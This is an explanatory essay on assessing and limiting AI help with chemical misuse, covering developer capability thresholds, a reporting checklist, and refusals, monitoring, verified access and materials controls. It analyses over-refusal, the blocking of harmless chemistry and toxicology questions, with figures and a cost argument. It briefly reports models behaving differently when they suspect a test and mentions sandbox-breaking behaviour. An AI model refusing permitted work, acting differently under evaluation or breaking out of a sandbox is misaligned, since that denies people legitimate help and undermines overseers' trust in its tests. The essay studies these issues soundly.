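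In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about safeguards and doesn't require proof that the model gives anyone uplift in chemistry. Anthropic made the same decision for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Amazon's finding of "below" doesn't contradict these decisions, because the models, the thresholds and the amount of evidence needed are all different.

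The CB-2 decision relies more on tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept the older model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well either model can substitute for scarce human experts. There is less evidence for chemistry than for biology. Only three experts appear to have assessed how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside review of that model's chemical and biological determination.

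Test results may be harder to trust for newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its refusal scores may overstate how often it refuses harmful requests in real use.

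When the evidence is weak, a developer must either impose safeguards that users may not need or rely on a finding of "no material uplift," which could leave people exposed to harm if the study was too small to detect a real effect. The developer should say which risk it has accepted and what evidence would change its mind.

### Judging the reporting

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests, so they depend on what developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories: relevance to the threat, test construction and grading, model elicitation (how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance), results, comparison scores, and interpretation. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

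STREAM grades how fully a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test can still score well. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not experiments like Amazon's. A developer can withhold details for safety reasons only if an independent body checks them and the report includes a statement from that body.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion.

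Reed and colleagues judged the three reports against STREAM, a standard they had helped to write and that didn't exist when the reports came out. Two of the three researchers usually graded each test separately before all three settled any differences, and they let the companies comment. Their findings are a fair account of what the reports contained in 2025, though today's reports may be better.

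One example shows how a missing detail can mislead. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version that required only one correct choice. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a clear improvement.

Reed and colleagues list a dozen "ChemBio" tests and describe only WMDP as having a chemistry part.

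Reflection's chemical section does well on some of the same criteria. It gives the number of questions, the format, the scoring method and the scores of competing models, and it explains what WMDP-Chem can't show. But it has no score from human chemists. It also doesn't state what score would have led Reflection to rate the risk above "Limited", so readers can't tell whether the rating depended on Beam's score.

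Amazon does better on that criterion. Gupta and colleagues published a numerical rule, so anyone can see what result would have counted as material uplift and argue that the threshold is too high. Anthropic falls somewhere between the two for Opus 5.5. It cites weaknesses that rule out CB-2, which implies that a model without them might cross the CB-2 threshold, but its summary gives no score at which that would happen.

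### Responses and the obstacles they preserve

A response to AI misuse can keep an obstacle in place, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, or make people less likely to try, which lowers the number of attempts.

| Response | Obstacle it preserves | Part of the sum it lowers | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The work of finding and planning | The success that AI adds | People whose honest questions look dangerous |
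| Monitoring | The difficulty of working unnoticed | Attempts, and success over a long project | All users, in lost privacy |
| Verified access | The need for training or an institution | Non-experts' success | Chemists who can't easily prove who they are |
| Controls on materials | The difficulty of getting chemicals and equipment | Everyone's success, with or without AI | Laboratories, schools and businesses that buy them |

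#### Refusals

Refusals take effect before anyone has planned or bought anything, and a developer can apply them to millions of conversations at little expense. Their main drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Reflection reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in its general safety tests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones.

Nearly everyone who asks about chemistry is honest, so even a low rate of wrongly refusing requests affects far more honest people than dishonest ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a model with Beam's refusal rates would turn away about 2,100 harmless requests for every harmful one. The real ratio is probably much lower, since safety tests tend to include harmless questions that look dangerous, but it would still be very high even if the model wrongly refused only 1% of ordinary questions.

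Developers can improve this trade-off. When Reflection enlarged the model it used to teach Beam safe behaviour from 100 billion parameters to 501 billion, over-refusals fell by 48.7%, though the score on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing a student's question from a poisoner's.

Chemists need tests that measure both how often a model answers dangerous chemistry questions and how often it refuses safe ones. Amazon's test uses drawings of 105 chemicals that experts classed as dangerous, safe or contested. To do well, a model has to recognise the chemical, answer the safe questions correctly and refuse the dangerous ones.

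#### Monitoring

Monitoring covers a series of requests instead of one. This suits agents because a long project leaves a longer record than a single answer. Developers can also focus monitoring on subjects where tests find a problem, as Amazon did for radiological topics.

A company that wants to notice a pattern over months has to keep records for that long, which reduces users' privacy. A chemist working on an unpatented compound has good reason to object. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention, along with price and safeguards, as a subject of customer feedback. Limits on who can read the records and how long a company keeps them would reduce the loss of privacy.

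#### Verified access for chemists

Verification lets a developer give different users different levels of help. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and anyone can use it. Mythos is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes. Life sciences organisations can apply through a verification programme that, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic recently expanded.

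How much verified access helps depends on whether experts or non-experts contribute more to the risk. If non-experts do, verified access removes much of the risk AI adds while leaving professionals free to work. If experts do, it helps less because many of them would qualify. A developer can then rely on a record of who asked for what, which may deter someone with a career to lose.

The checks are easiest to pass for people at large companies and universities. A retired chemist, a teacher or a two-person start-up in a country with few recognised institutions may have equally good reasons to ask but much more trouble proving them. A programme for the life sciences also may not suit someone who makes paints or batteries. Chemists would benefit from a programme designed for their work and open to individuals as well as organisations.

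#### Controls on materials

Unlike AI safeguards, controls on chemicals and equipment work whether a person's plan came from an agent, a library or a friend. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* makes a similar point about biology, where stronger interventions may be possible at the steps after someone obtains information.

In the first version of the invented example, AI that doubles non-experts' chance of success raises the total from 0.012 to 0.022 expected successes a year. If controls then halve everyone's chance of success, the total falls to 0.011, slightly lower than before AI. A safeguard that removed all of the AI's help would only bring the total back to 0.012. Real controls may do much less than halve the chance, but any reduction they achieve applies to experts and non-experts alike.

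The extra forms and delays these controls create fall mainly on hospitals, farms, factories and schools, because most chemicals that need watching have ordinary uses. Governments can limit this burden by focusing on the few materials that matter most for weapons and by letting ordinary buyers purchase small quantities without a permit.

The four responses act at different stages, so none of them has to work perfectly. If refusals and controls on materials would each stop half of the people who would otherwise succeed, and the two work independently, a quarter would still succeed. In practice the share could be higher, if people who get past one are better than average at getting past the other.

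### The cost to chemistry and the case against restriction

Anthropic's changes to its biology safeguards give some idea of how much legitimate work a cautious filter can block. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, at least that share of Fable 5.1's biology blocks did not improve safety.

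These safeguards still cover most biology research tasks, though when Fable blocks a biology request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 5, instead of a refusal. Constantin lists toxicology among the dual-use work that remained off limits in August. Toxicologists study how chemicals hurt people in order to set safe exposure limits and treat poisoning, so blocking their questions may hinder that work.

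Opponents of restriction can argue that its drawbacks are certain while its benefits are speculative. Students and chemists lose time to refusals every day, but no study has yet shown that AI materially helps non-experts plan chemical misuse, let alone carry it out. The information is public anyway, so a refusal may only send an honest person to a worse source. Someone who asks which cleaning products are unsafe to store together, for example, needs a clear answer.

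The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose benefits go beyond convenience. Researchers can study these models and repeat earlier results without a company withdrawing access, laboratories can keep confidential data on their own computers, and a few companies can't decide what everyone may ask. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes these benefits but notes that its risk framework doesn't weigh them against marginal risk or account for the benefits lost by not releasing a model. Finding some marginal risk therefore doesn't by itself show that restriction is worthwhile.

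To extend the invented example, suppose each successful attack injures 100 people, and a restriction completely prevents AI from doubling non-experts' chance of success. The restriction then prevents an average of 0.01 attacks a year, or one injury a year. Suppose it also takes an hour a month from each of the region's 10,000 expert chemists. That is 120,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 65 full-time chemists, some of whom may be developing medicines or safer products. If non-experts succeed only 0.001% of the time without AI, a restriction that prevents even a tenfold rise takes up the same number of hours but prevents an average of one injury every 11 years.

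Many people would reject the restriction in the second case and hesitate in the first. One injury a year is also only an average. Here it means 100 injuries at once about once a century, and a society may reasonably give up more to avoid a disaster. But the lost time is easier to change than the risk. If better filters and quick verification cut it from an hour a month to five minutes, the total loss falls to the work of about five chemists, and the restriction becomes much easier to defend even if beginners' chances of success remain unknown.
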